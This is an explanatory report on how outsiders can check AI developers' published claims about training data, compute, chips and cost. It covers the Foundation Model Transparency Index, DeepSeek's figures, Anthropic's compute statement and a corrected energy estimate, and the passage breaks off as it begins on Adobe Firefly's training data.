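# Checking the Accuracy of AI Developers' Claims About How Their Models Were Trained

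## What developers report about training and how transparency audits treat it

Companies that develop large AI models publish statements about how much text they used, how many chips they ran and for how long, what the work cost, and which earlier model they started from. These training claims appear in technical papers, in model cards (short documents that accompany a release) and, under some recent laws, in mandatory filings. Investors read them to judge what a competitive model costs, authors and publishers to find out whether a company used their work, and researchers to compare models. In most cases, only the developer has the records that would show whether a claim is true.

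A developer discloses a training claim by publishing it, whether or not the claim is true. Verifying the claim means testing it against evidence that the developer does not control or could not easily fake. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known audit of AI companies, measures disclosure, but its scores are easy to misread as a measure of honesty.

### Training in brief

A language model consists largely of numbers called weights, which determine what text it produces from a given input. Training sets these weights. In pre-training, the developer runs a huge body of text through the model as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model predicts each next token, and a program adjusts the weights slightly after every batch of text to improve the predictions. A pre-trained model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer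 turns it into a usable one by training it further on example answers, people's ratings of its answers, or problems whose solutions a computer can check.

Developers measure training computation in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and a commercial training run can take hundreds of sextillions of them (a sextillion is 10^21). Before the final run, developers make many smaller experimental runs, and some runs fail. A published figure can be several times larger if it includes these as well as the final run.

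### Three families of claim

Data claims cover how many tokens a model was trained on, which sources they came from, under what licences, and whether people or other models wrote some of the data for the purpose. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported a training corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the company gave no figure for its newer model a year later.

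The second family covers compute, hardware and cost. Writer, an American company that sells models to businesses, reported training on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips for 74 days, for a total of 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) published those figures along with Writer's figures for energy (812 megawatt-hours) and carbon emissions (207 tonnes).

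Claims about methods and base models describe the stages of training and what the developer built on. BigScience, an open research collaboration, made BLOOM-Z by further training an earlier model, BLOOM, and documented how it did so. EleutherAI, a research group with ties to the project, points to those details in its account of BLOOM-Z. Claims about distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another model, are more commercially sensitive. A developer that has distilled a competitor's model has a motive to keep quiet about it.

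### Four properties and five failures

Suppose Larkfield, an invented company, publishes this sentence about its new model: "We trained on 2 trillion tokens of public web text, using 1,000 chips for 60 days, at a cost of $5 million."

The claim is disclosed because Larkfield has published it. It is accurate if the figures match what happened. It is complete if it leaves out nothing it should include, such as another dataset or training run. It is verifiable if an outsider can test it against evidence that Larkfield does not control or could not easily fake. For example, a spreadsheet that Larkfield made last week is weak evidence of 60 days' work, while meter readings from the electricity company are better evidence.

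Published figures can have one of these properties without the others. Larkfield might, for example, publish accurate figures that nobody outside the company can check. Completeness is the hardest to establish, because the evidence has to show that nothing was left out. An invoice for 1,000 chips supports the claim that Larkfield had 1,000 chips, but it doesn't rule out that Larkfield rented 2,000 more from another company.

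The sentence can fail in five ways:

- It can be false. Larkfield used 3,000 chips, knew it, and published 1,000 to look efficient.
- It can be too narrow in scope. The $5 million is a true figure for the final run, but readers take it for the cost of developing the model, which also included months of experiments.
- It can be incomplete. Larkfield did use 2 trillion tokens of web text. It also used a collection of books, which the sentence omits.
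- It can be honestly mistaken. An engineer counted the tokens before a filter removed the duplicates, and nobody corrected the figure.
- It can be impossible to check. Every figure may be right, but Larkfield has released no weights, no data and no records, so an outsider can only believe it or not.

Narrow claims and incomplete claims are similar, but an incomplete claim leaves out something it purports to cover. A cost figure explicitly labelled "final run" is complete even if a newspaper later misquotes it, while a list of data sources that omits the books is incomplete. Outsiders usually cannot tell a lie from an honest mistake, so showing that Larkfield's chip count is wrong does not show that anyone lied.

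### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores a claim

Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produced the 2025 edition of the Index, the third since 2023. They score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators for one flagship foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others adapt to many uses. Of these indicators, 34 are "upstream", meaning they concern the data, compute, methods and cost that went into the model. A typical one reads, "Is the amount of compute used in the model's final training run disclosed?" Because this indicator covers only whether the company disclosed a number, a company can earn a yes even if the number is wrong.

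Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer) wrote their own reports, answering the indicators one by one. They had four weeks, with up to two more on request. For the other six (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), the team wrote the reports from what the companies had already published, including websites, code repositories, model cards and papers. An AI agent ran a parallel search to catch what the researchers had missed.

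The agent could search only web domains belonging to the company under review. Wan and colleagues likewise count only official company communications throughout the Index. They explain that statements by other parties, such as the media, might bias the results and might not have been confirmed as accurate by the company. This rule is sensible for measuring what companies disclose, but it also excludes most of the evidence that could show a disclosure to be wrong.

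Two team members then independently scored each of the 13 companies on 100 indicators, for a total of 1,300 items. They disagreed on 138 items and settled these by discussion. The reported agreement rate, 89.4%, is the highest of any edition. Each company then received its scores and could respond. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by 9.71 points.

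The agreement rate measures how consistently two people apply the same rule to the same text. If Larkfield reported 1,000 chips when it had used 3,000, both scorers would read "1,000 chips" and find the indicator satisfied, and the item would count as an agreement. A second scorer catches careless reading and vague criteria but cannot catch a false figure, because both scorers work from the developer's own statement. The companies correct errors in their replies, but only the ones they choose to correct. Wan and colleagues describe no step in their methods for comparing disclosures with outside evidence.

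Companies averaged 26% on the nine compute indicators. IBM and Writer scored 100%, based on figures they supplied themselves. They were also the only companies to disclose what their models cost. IBM put the total for its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million: $4 million for data processing, $2 million for hyperparameter searches (trial runs to find good training settings), $2 million for the final pre-training run, and $2 million for post-training and its experiments. Writer put its cost at roughly $7–8 million, about $6 million of it for compute.

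IBM's breakdown is unusually useful, partly because it shows how much scope matters. If IBM had published only the cost of the final pre-training run, the figure would have been true but only one fifth of the total. The disclosure still has a small scope problem, because the $10 million refers to Granite 3 8B, while the flagship under review was Granite 3.3. None of this suggests that IBM's numbers are wrong. But Wan and colleagues say that outsiders would find a model's cost very difficult to estimate, so readers of the Index have little besides IBM's own statement to rely on for the cost.

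The Index relies most on the company's word in the part that concerns training. For 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that had written their own reports scored a point, compared with 17% of the indicators about the model itself and 22% of those about its use. Much of what the public learns about training therefore comes from documents that companies prepared for the audit.

Claims that a developer did not do something are even harder to check. Between the 2023 and 2024 editions, the average score on data labour (the people who write and label training data) rose from 17% to 50%. Bommasani and colleagues attribute much of the rise to developers, including Microsoft and Mistral, that reported using no such labour from outside their own organisations. The remaining 11 developers averaged 36%. Such a report is a completeness claim, which an auditor could test only with access to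 contracts and payrolls.

### What the Index team has written about verification

The Index's papers mention the problem several times but don't treat it as a central limitation of the scores. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the paper that launched the project, lists making information verifiable as one benefit of disclosure. It also warns that companies can game transparency, and acknowledges that its scoring was generous, since disclosures that deserved half a point were usually rounded up.

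Companies chose their own flagship models in 2024, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged in that year's paper that "we do not have sufficient insight into a company's operations" to confirm that the chosen model was the most significant one. A company could have picked its best-documented model to raise its score. The same lack of insight would seem to keep the researchers from confirming chip counts and token counts, though they do not say so.

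Social media companies have published transparency reports since 2010. In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) note that these companies rarely give outsiders enough access to validate the contents, so the information may be inaccurate. The researchers accept that such criticisms are often valid. Their six design principles for AI companies' reports include standard indicators and stated methods of calculation, which would make claims easier to compare, but do not include independent checking.

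The 2025 Index gives companies some credit for making their claims checkable. It has indicators for releasing weights, releasing code that others could use to train the model, giving a third party direct access to the training data, and describing the data in enough detail for an outsider to rebuild it. IBM was the only company to score on the code indicator. The Index therefore partly measures whether companies supply the means to check their claims, but others have to do the checking.

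Google told the Index team that it does not publish FLOP counts because competitors could combine them with the model's size, its architecture and a summary of its training data to work out its approach. An outsider needs roughly the same information to test one figure against another, so a company that guards against reverse engineering also makes its claims harder to verify, whatever its intentions.

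### The critics, and the case for scoring disclosure anyway

Within days of the Index's first edition, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes a newsletter on open models, objected that it compared open models, whose weights anyone can download, directly with closed ones. With closed models, Lambert (2023) argued in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, "you cannot verify most of the claims made around transparency". Lambert and three colleagues argued in a longer critique, which EleutherAI also published, that without the weights and the training data many claims in a model report are "unverifiable beyond the word of the organization which owns it". But by their count, releasing the weights and data was worth a total of 3 points out of 100 on the Index.

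The critics also objected that GPT-4, OpenAI's closed model, received half the points for "Methods" and "Model Basics", although in their view OpenAI had disclosed nothing of substance about how it made the model. They argued that a company could raise its score by hiring people to write documents that address each indicator, without changing what it does. They also pointed out that the scorers marked BLOOM-Z as not reporting who owned the computers used to train it, when the BLOOM-Z paper did report this. The critics acknowledge having a stake in that model, since they had worked on it or belonged to institutions that had.

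The critics are right about verification, though releasing weights solves less than their argument may suggest. An outsider can count the parameters of a downloaded model and probe it for traces of its training text, but the weights contain no record of what the developer spent or how many experiments it ran first. Openness also doesn't guarantee disclosure. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all release weights, yet all three ranked in the bottom half of the 2025 Index. Some of the criticism may have influenced the Index team, which added the indicators for training code and data replicability in 2025 and thanks Lambert for reviewing the new list.

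The argument for scoring disclosure is that someone can later contradict a published claim, because it has a date, an author and definite content. A company that publishes nothing avoids the risk of being contradicted. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* makes a version of this argument when it says that transparency helps to expose malpractice and enables the public to respond.

Writer's 2024 figures appear inconsistent. The company reported using 1,024 chips for 74 days and a total of 910,000 chip-hours, but 1,024 chips running around the clock for 74 days come to 1,024 × 74 × 24, or about 1.82 million chip-hours, twice the reported total. The explanation may be innocent. Half the chips may have been idle on average, the figures may cover different stretches of work, or someone may have made a mistake. The audit by Bommasani and colleagues did not catch the discrepancy and prints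 the figures side by side without comment. Writer earned roughly half its points that year from newly published information, including these figures. Readers can check the figures against each other only because Writer published all three, and a FLOP total alone would not have allowed this check.

This argument works only while companies keep publishing, and the trend is poor. The Index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because the team changed the indicators and the set of companies. According to the project's own web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. If the Index team also demanded proof of every figure, it might well receive fewer figures. This is a reason to have one group collect claims and others test them.

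The wider programme of testing goes back at least to 2020, when Miles Brundage and colleagues published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report on mechanisms for supporting verifiable claims. All three editions of the Index cite it. The idea is that developers should support each claim with evidence that other people can check. Larkfield would have to attach more than a signature to its statement about 1,000 chips and 60 days. It could provide the model's weights, the electricity company's meter readings, or a letter from an outside assessor who had seen the invoices.

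## Checking figures for compute, cost and chips

The conflict in Writer's 2024 figures is easy to see because chips, days and chip-hours depend on one another. The FLOP total also depends on them, so it can help identify which figure is wrong. Each of Writer's A100 chips can do at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. If all 1,024 ran for the full 74 days, the reported 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP would be 40% of their peak capacity, which is ordinary for a large run. If they ran for only the 910,000 chip-hours that Writer also reported, it would be 80%, which would be extraordinary. The chip-hours total is therefore probably wrong. Idle chips are a poor explanation for the gap, because the half in use would still have had to run at 80% of peak speed.

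A check like this takes a few minutes and needs no cooperation from the developer. It can expose inconsistent figures, but it is much less able to confirm that consistent figures are true, as the long argument over the Chinese developer DeepSeek shows.

### Two counts of the same arithmetic

One way to calculate training compute starts from the model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

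Parameters are the model's weights. For each token, the model multiplies a number by each weight and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. The formula counts only active parameters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which divide most of their weights into blocks and pass each token through only a few of them. The weights in the other blocks require no arithmetic for that token. The formula slightly underestimates the total because it leaves out some smaller operations, such as comparing tokens with one another across a long text.

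The other way starts from the hardware:

training FLOP = chips × time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

The manufacturer publishes the chip's peak speed. Utilisation is the share of that speed that the training run uses for useful arithmetic. It is always well below 100%, because chips wait for data from other chips, stop to save checkpoints, and break. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Published values are scarce. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large database of AI models, had utilisation estimates for only 22 models when it analysed what drives the growth of training compute.

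If a developer publishes its model's parameter count, training tokens, chips and training days, anyone can calculate the utilisation those figures imply and judge whether it is believable. For example, the invented company Larkfield says it trained a model on 2 trillion tokens using 1,000 chips for 60 days. At a peak of 10^15 operations a second per chip, its cluster could do at most 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. If the model has 700 billion parameters, all active, the training would take 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so at least one of the figures is false. With 100 billion parameters, the implied utilisation is 23%, which is believable. With 7 billion, it is under 2%, which is possible but would give an outsider reason to ask what else the chips were doing.

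### DeepSeek-V3 worked through

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives every number used in the two formulas. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a variant of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 55 days.

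Multiplying 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for training the model. The hardware ran for 2.664 million chip-hours, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds. In early 2025 Epoch AI assumed a peak of 1.5 × 10^15 operations a second per chip. At that rate, the cluster could have done 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing the first total by the second gives a utilisation of about 23%.

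That percentage depends heavily on the assumed peak. Epoch AI's figure is for a version of the chip on a plug-in card, using an 8-bit number format. DeepSeek's report describes servers in which Nvidia's NVLink and NVSwitch connect eight chips, which suggests that DeepSeek used a faster version. DeepSeek also did some of the arithmetic in 16-bit format, which runs at half the speed of 8-bit on this chip.

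| Assumed chip and number format | Peak operations per second | Implied utilisation | Minimum chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in card, 8-bit | 1.5 × 10^15 | 23% | 0.61 million |
| Faster server version, 8-bit | 1.98 × 10^15 | 17% | 0.46 million |
| Faster server version, 16-bit | 0.99 × 10^15 | 35% | 0.92 million |

The last column shows how long the run would take at 100% utilisation, which no real cluster reaches. DeepSeek reported between three and six times that minimum. A claim of 300,000 chip-hours for the same model and tokens would have been false, however good its engineers were.

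Counting parameters that most tokens don't use can produce a false alarm. Someone who puts all 671 billion parameters into the first formula gets 6 × 10^25 FLOP, about four times what the cluster could have done at Epoch AI's assumed peak, and might conclude from this error that DeepSeek lied about its chips.

The 23% utilization is surprisingly low, given how many people suspected DeepSeek of understating its costs. Epoch AI attributes it to communication between chips. In each of 58 layers, the model sends every token to eight experts, mostly on other chips, as a list of 7,168 16-bit numbers. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, that is about 10^20 bytes. Sending it all over the slower network between servers would take more than 11 days, and each training step includes several such transfers. Together they could easily take longer than the 55 days the run lasted. DeepSeek avoided this by overlapping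 communication with computation and by placing experts that work together near each other in the network.

Comparing DeepSeek with another developer avoids the question of peak speed. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the reported training figures for Apertus-70B, an open Swiss model: 70 billion parameters, all active, about 15 trillion tokens, and about 6 million hours on H200 chips, which match the H100 in arithmetic speed. That is roughly 1.05 × 10^18 useful operations per chip-hour, against 1.23 × 10^18 for DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, says that the H800 has the same computing power as the H100 but a slower connection to other chips. On that basis, DeepSeek got about 17% more useful computation from each chip-hour than the Swiss team, which is a good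 result but would not require anything secret.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a similar result using its own scaling formulas, which give 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours. The FLOP figure is more useful as support because the chip-hours depend on an assumed speed per chip, which is partly a guess about utilisation.

Some sceptics argued instead from the model's quality. They said DeepSeek must have used more compute than it admitted, because Llama 3 70B took about twice the reported amount and does worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI answers that Llama lacks several of the design improvements in DeepSeek-V3. This answer is reasonable, since DeepSeek published those designs and other developers can try them, but it also means that a model's quality is a poor guide to the compute used to train it.

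### What consistent numbers leave open

Agreement between published figures is weak evidence of accuracy if one may have been calculated from the other. DeepSeek gives 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly its total of 2.664 million chip-hours, so one figure may have been calculated from the other. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 H800s and a total of about 258,048 chip-hours. That is exactly 512 chips × 21 days × 24 hours, so the total may have been calculated rather than measured. Comparing figures tests their accuracy only when they come from separate records, such as a token count from the software that prepares the data and chip-hours from the software that schedules jobs on the cluster.

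A developer could also pass these checks with false figures by changing them in proportion. Suppose DeepSeek had really trained on 29.6 trillion tokens using 5.3 million chip-hours, and halved both figures before publishing. The implied utilisation would still be 23%, and every ratio above would be unchanged. An outsider would need other evidence, such as the model having more knowledge than the declared number of tokens could account for, and nobody can measure that precisely.

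A parameter count is harder to fake if the developer releases the weights. Epoch AI multiplied out the dimensions in DeepSeek-V3's public configuration file and got 653 billion parameters for the routed experts alone, which fits the reported total of 671 billion. No file gives the number of training tokens, so that figure can't be checked the same way.

Outsiders can't run this test if a developer leaves out even one number. OpenAI reported 2.1 million H100 hours for gpt-oss, a 120-billion-parameter open-weight model with about 5 billion active parameters, but *Buy versus Build an LLM* has no token count for it. At DeepSeek's rate of useful work, those hours would have been enough for about 86 trillion tokens, nearly six times DeepSeek's total. OpenAI more likely spent many of them on reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently, but an outsider can't confirm this without the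 token count.

### The $5.576 million figure

DeepSeek's cost claim is the chip-hours multiplied by a price. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The total, 2.788 million, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, comes to $5.576 million. In the same paragraph, DeepSeek says that it is "excluding the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments". (Ablation experiments remove or change one part of a design to see what difference it makes.)

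The caveat got less attention than the number, and after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025, many people read "$6 million" as the cost of developing a leading model. Patel and colleagues called the headline figure wrong and compared it to quoting one line of a product's parts list as the cost of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and another $944 million to operate, and that the company had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation.

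These numbers are hundreds of times larger than DeepSeek's, but they measure something else. The $1.6 billion is the cost of equipment that lasts for years and that DeepSeek shares with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer. They use it for trading, research, training and serving users. The $5.576 million is a notional rent for the part of that equipment used to train one model over about eight weeks. A fleet of 50,000 chips would complete the 2.788 million chip-hours in about 56 hours. The two dollar figures can both be right, and Patel and colleagues do not dispute the chip-hours.

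Patel and colleagues' estimate gives some support to the suggestion that $2 per chip-hour is a fair rent. If the combined $2.5 billion covers 50,000 chips running continuously for four years, each chip-hour costs about $1.45. That figure is low, because real fleets have idle hours and this one includes cheaper chips. The estimate is also weakened as evidence because, for the details, it refers readers to the firm's own model of the chip market.

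Post-training accounts for only $10,000 of the $5.576 million total in DeepSeek's table, and that figure deserves more suspicion than it has received. DeepSeek says it used this stage to pass on reasoning ability from its R1 series of models, but the table has no line for training those models or producing their answers. The general caveat about prior research may cover the omission, but anyone who wanted to repeat the work for the stated total would need to have an R1 model already.

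Every large developer's training figures depend on whether they cover only the final run or the whole development programme. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more in total when experiments are included, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A company can therefore accurately report a falling figure for training while spending more on development every year.

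### An estimate for R1, and DeepSeek's own figure

DeepSeek did not at first disclose the cost of training R1 from V3. Patel and colleagues thought this omission was deliberate, and argued that the real figure would reveal that DeepSeek had more chips than the public account suggested. Epoch AI tried to estimate the cost from information in the R1 paper.

R1's added training was mostly reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a question many times and a program adjusts the weights towards the answers that score well. Epoch AI inferred about 8,000 training steps and an average answer of 4,000 tokens from charts in the paper. It took the other two inputs, 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers per question, from DeepSeek's earlier work, and warned that they were the largest source of uncertainty. Multiplying the four figures gives about 2 trillion tokens. At 8 operations per active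 parameter per token, that comes to 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cost roughly $1 million if the chips ran as efficiently as in pre-training. A second round of training might have doubled the cost, and a smaller batch of questions might have halved it, so Epoch AI left its estimate at $1 million.

In September 2025 DeepSeek published a revised R1 paper in *Nature*, with a supplement listing the chip-hours: 101,000 H800 hours for R1-Zero, the first reasoning version, 5,000 for creating training examples and 41,000 for R1 itself. At $2 an hour, the total of 147,000 comes to $294,000. Epoch AI's estimate was therefore about 3.4 times too high, a reasonable result given that some inputs were missing.

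The inputs were much further off. According to the *Nature* paper, each step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 answers, whereas Epoch AI had assumed 65,536. Over the 10,400 steps that DeepSeek reported, the model wrote about 5 million answers, roughly a hundredth of the assumed number. Putting these figures into Epoch AI's formula, with its answer length and peak speed, gives a chip utilisation of about 1%, or somewhat more if the answers were longer. Epoch AI had dismissed even 5% as unrealistically low. It had greatly overestimated both the amount of work and the efficiency, and the two errors largely cancelled out. The estimate's closeness to the published figure therefore did not confirm the reasoning behind it.

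Publication in *Nature* does not verify the $294,000 figure, because DeepSeek supplied the hours behind it. Peer reviewers can question a manuscript and ask for more detail, and the detail added here made the calculation above possible, but readers still have to trust the hours reported. The $294,000 also covers only the training added to V3, so anyone who quotes it as the full cost of R1 leaves out at least $5.576 million for V3 itself.

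### Anthropic and the outside estimates

Most closed developers publish too little for either formula to be used. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute it knows. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, an efficient model for its time, the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure. The method is likely to overestimate compute when a developer gets unusually good results from the compute it uses.

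*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which Anthropic published in December 2026, gives the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before post-training. In a rare statement about compute, the post also said that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute and that some models used far less than 10^26 FLOP, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

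Epoch AI's list of the largest models neither confirms nor contradicts this. Its Claude entries stop at 2025:

| Model | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Speculative |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |

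Only the estimate for Opus 4 is above 10^26, and Epoch AI's range for it is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the true figure could be well below 10^26. Some of the entries also rely on Anthropic's statements. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, starts from the company's comment that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". If such an estimate later agrees with an Anthropic statement, the agreement is only partly independent confirmation.

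Anthropic had corrected outsiders' figures downward before. In early 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's", while reports had put it in the billions (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*). That March, the software developer and blogger Willison (2025) relayed Anthropic's message that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model, though future models would be much bigger.

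The December statement quickly changed some minds. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed to a clarification that the figure includes post-training, which rules out a figure that covers only pretraining. Vladimir Nesov, who had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 series, replied with a lower guess. Nesov reached it by cutting the assumed number of active parameters from about 650 billion to 450 billion and changing the assumed number format, chip efficiency and ratio of tokens to parameters. None of those values is public. An outsider can adjust these assumptions to match almost any total that Anthropic announces, so a match is no evidence that the total is right. Nesov also noticed the word "most", which means the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

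Spending data cannot settle the question either. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If chips work at the rate DeepSeek's did and cost $2 an hour each, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $160 million. The quarter's spending could have paid for about 60 such runs, but it also had to cover experiments and running models for customers.

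McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information harms Anthropic competitively, and argued for a lower regulatory threshold that would cover more of the company's own models. That counts a little in favour of the claim. But by saying it needed less compute than people think, Anthropic is also advertising its efficiency. The claim is specific enough for someone to contradict, but outsiders cannot test it until Anthropic publishes parameter counts, token counts or chip-hours.

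### An energy estimate that was 88 times too high

Outside estimates have been wrong by far more than a factor of two or three. In 2019 Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum, then at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, estimated that Google's automated search for a better language-model design had emitted about 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes. Google had used the search to find a model called the Evolved Transformer. Newspapers and other researchers repeated the comparison for years, often as if it described the training of a single ordinary model.

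David Patterson and colleagues at Google and Berkeley recalculated the figure in 2021, in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, and got 3.2 tonnes, which meant the original estimate was 88 times too high. Most of the difference arose because Strubell's team had assumed that Google used a full-size model at every step of its search. Google had used a small stand-in model and scaled up only the winner, so the energy estimate was 18.7 times too high. The rest came from assuming average chips, data centres and electricity supply, when Google's were more efficient and cleaner.

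Strubell's team made sensible assumptions where the original paper was unclear, and only insiders could have corrected them. Patterson's co-authors included the people who had run the search and had its records, though Google also had an interest in a smaller number. Their correction is persuasive because they identified the specific step that went wrong, and readers can follow the reasoning to see that the search used a smaller model. Anthropic did not identify such a step when it corrected its outside estimators.

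It is also unclear what energy figures cover. Writer's reported 812 megawatt-hours come to about 446 watts per chip if the chips ran for the full 74 days, and 892 watts if they ran for the shorter time implied by the chip-hours total. An A100 alone draws up to 400 watts, while its share of a fully loaded server is about 800. Either wattage is possible, depending on whether Writer counted chips or whole servers, so the energy figure doesn't help find the mistake here.

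### Which chips did DeepSeek use?

In February 2026 Reuters reported that a senior US official had said DeepSeek trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from export to China. The official said the chips were in a data centre in Inner Mongolia and expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of them from the model, but did not say how the government got this information.

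Neither formula can test this. The first has no term for hardware, because a given model and a given number of tokens take the same number of operations on any chip. The second includes a peak speed, but a developer could adjust the reported hours to match the chip it claims to have used. A Blackwell chip does 8-bit arithmetic a little over twice as fast as an H800, so a company could report slightly more than two H800 hours for every Blackwell hour, and the implied utilisation would look normal.

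The allegation needs as much scrutiny as a denial from DeepSeek would. It came from an unnamed official who published no evidence, and whose government was in the middle of an argument over chip exports. The prediction that DeepSeek would erase the traces is a further problem, because it lets the absence of traces count as support. The government may well have good intelligence, but an outsider who has only its public statement and whatever DeepSeek says about its hardware needs evidence that neither side controls.

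### Supplier records, satellites and power meters

Nvidia knows a good deal about what its customers buy and how they use it. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the US House select committee on China, wrote to the commerce secretary about documents the committee had obtained from Nvidia. According to the letter, the documents show that Nvidia's engineers helped DeepSeek train more efficiently, and an internal report states that V3's full training took only 2.788 million H800 hours.

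This may not be independent support for DeepSeek's figure. The number is identical to the one in DeepSeek's public report, and the letter also quotes a phrase, "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", that appears word for word in that report. An Nvidia employee may have copied both. The documents are better evidence that DeepSeek ran H800s and that Nvidia's staff worked with it on them. A support log or performance measurement from before December 2024 would be much stronger evidence of the chip-hours than a later summary.

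Nvidia's sales records, like Larkfield's invoice for 1,000 chips, don't rule out chips from other sources. The Blackwell allegation concerns chips that would be missing even from accurate sales records. Even a complete list of DeepSeek's chips would not show which of them trained a particular model. Patel and colleagues think the company had about 10,000 H800s, five times what V3 needed.

Satellite images can set an upper limit on a data centre's computing capacity. Analysts count the cooling units on and around the building, estimate how much heat they can remove, and use that to work out how much electricity the computers can use and roughly how many chips it could power. Building permits and the size of the neighbouring substation help narrow the range. The method suits the largest sites, which are hard to hide and growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing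 capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Overhead imagery is of little use for checking a training run the size of DeepSeek's V3. With their servers and cooling, 2,048 H800s draw about 3 megawatts, less than many ordinary commercial data centres use, and the building that houses them looks like an ordinary warehouse with fans. An image of a much larger site would show that DeepSeek could have used more chips, which nobody doubts, but not whether those chips were H800s or Blackwells.

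Power records come closer to measuring the run itself. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, pre-training V3 should have used about 3.7 gigawatt-hours. If DeepSeek had used ten times the chip-hours it reported, the electricity bill would have shown about 37 gigawatt-hours. Such a bill would be hard to fake, but the test works only if the cluster has its own meter. On a shared site, the bill also covers experiments, other models and other customers, and an auditor would have to rely on the developer to say which part belonged to the run. A meter also can't distinguish one efficient Blackwell from two slower chips that together draw the same power. An auditor would have to trace particular chips through shipping records or read their serial numbers on site to find out which kind was used.

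## Statements about data and methods that were later disputed or corrected

The numbers of chips, hours and tokens constrain one another, so a false figure for one may be inconsistent with the others. Claims about data sources, base models and training methods can rarely be checked this way. If Larkfield leaves a collection of books out of its list of sources, the remaining list still looks plausible. Outsiders who have caught such omissions have usually relied on a record the developer made for another purpose, such as a chat message, an internal email or a name left in a product.

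### Adobe Firefly

Adobe released its image generator Firefly in 2023 and called it "commercially safe". Bloomberg's *Adobe's 'Ethical' AI Firefly Used Rivals' AI Images for Training* (2024) reports that the company said it had trained the model mainly on Adobe Stock, its library of hundreds of millions of licensed images. Competitors such as Midjourney had trained their models on images scraped from the internet. Adobe also promised business customers protection against copyright claims, according to Tom's Guide's *Adobe Firefly used thousands of Midjourney images in training*.

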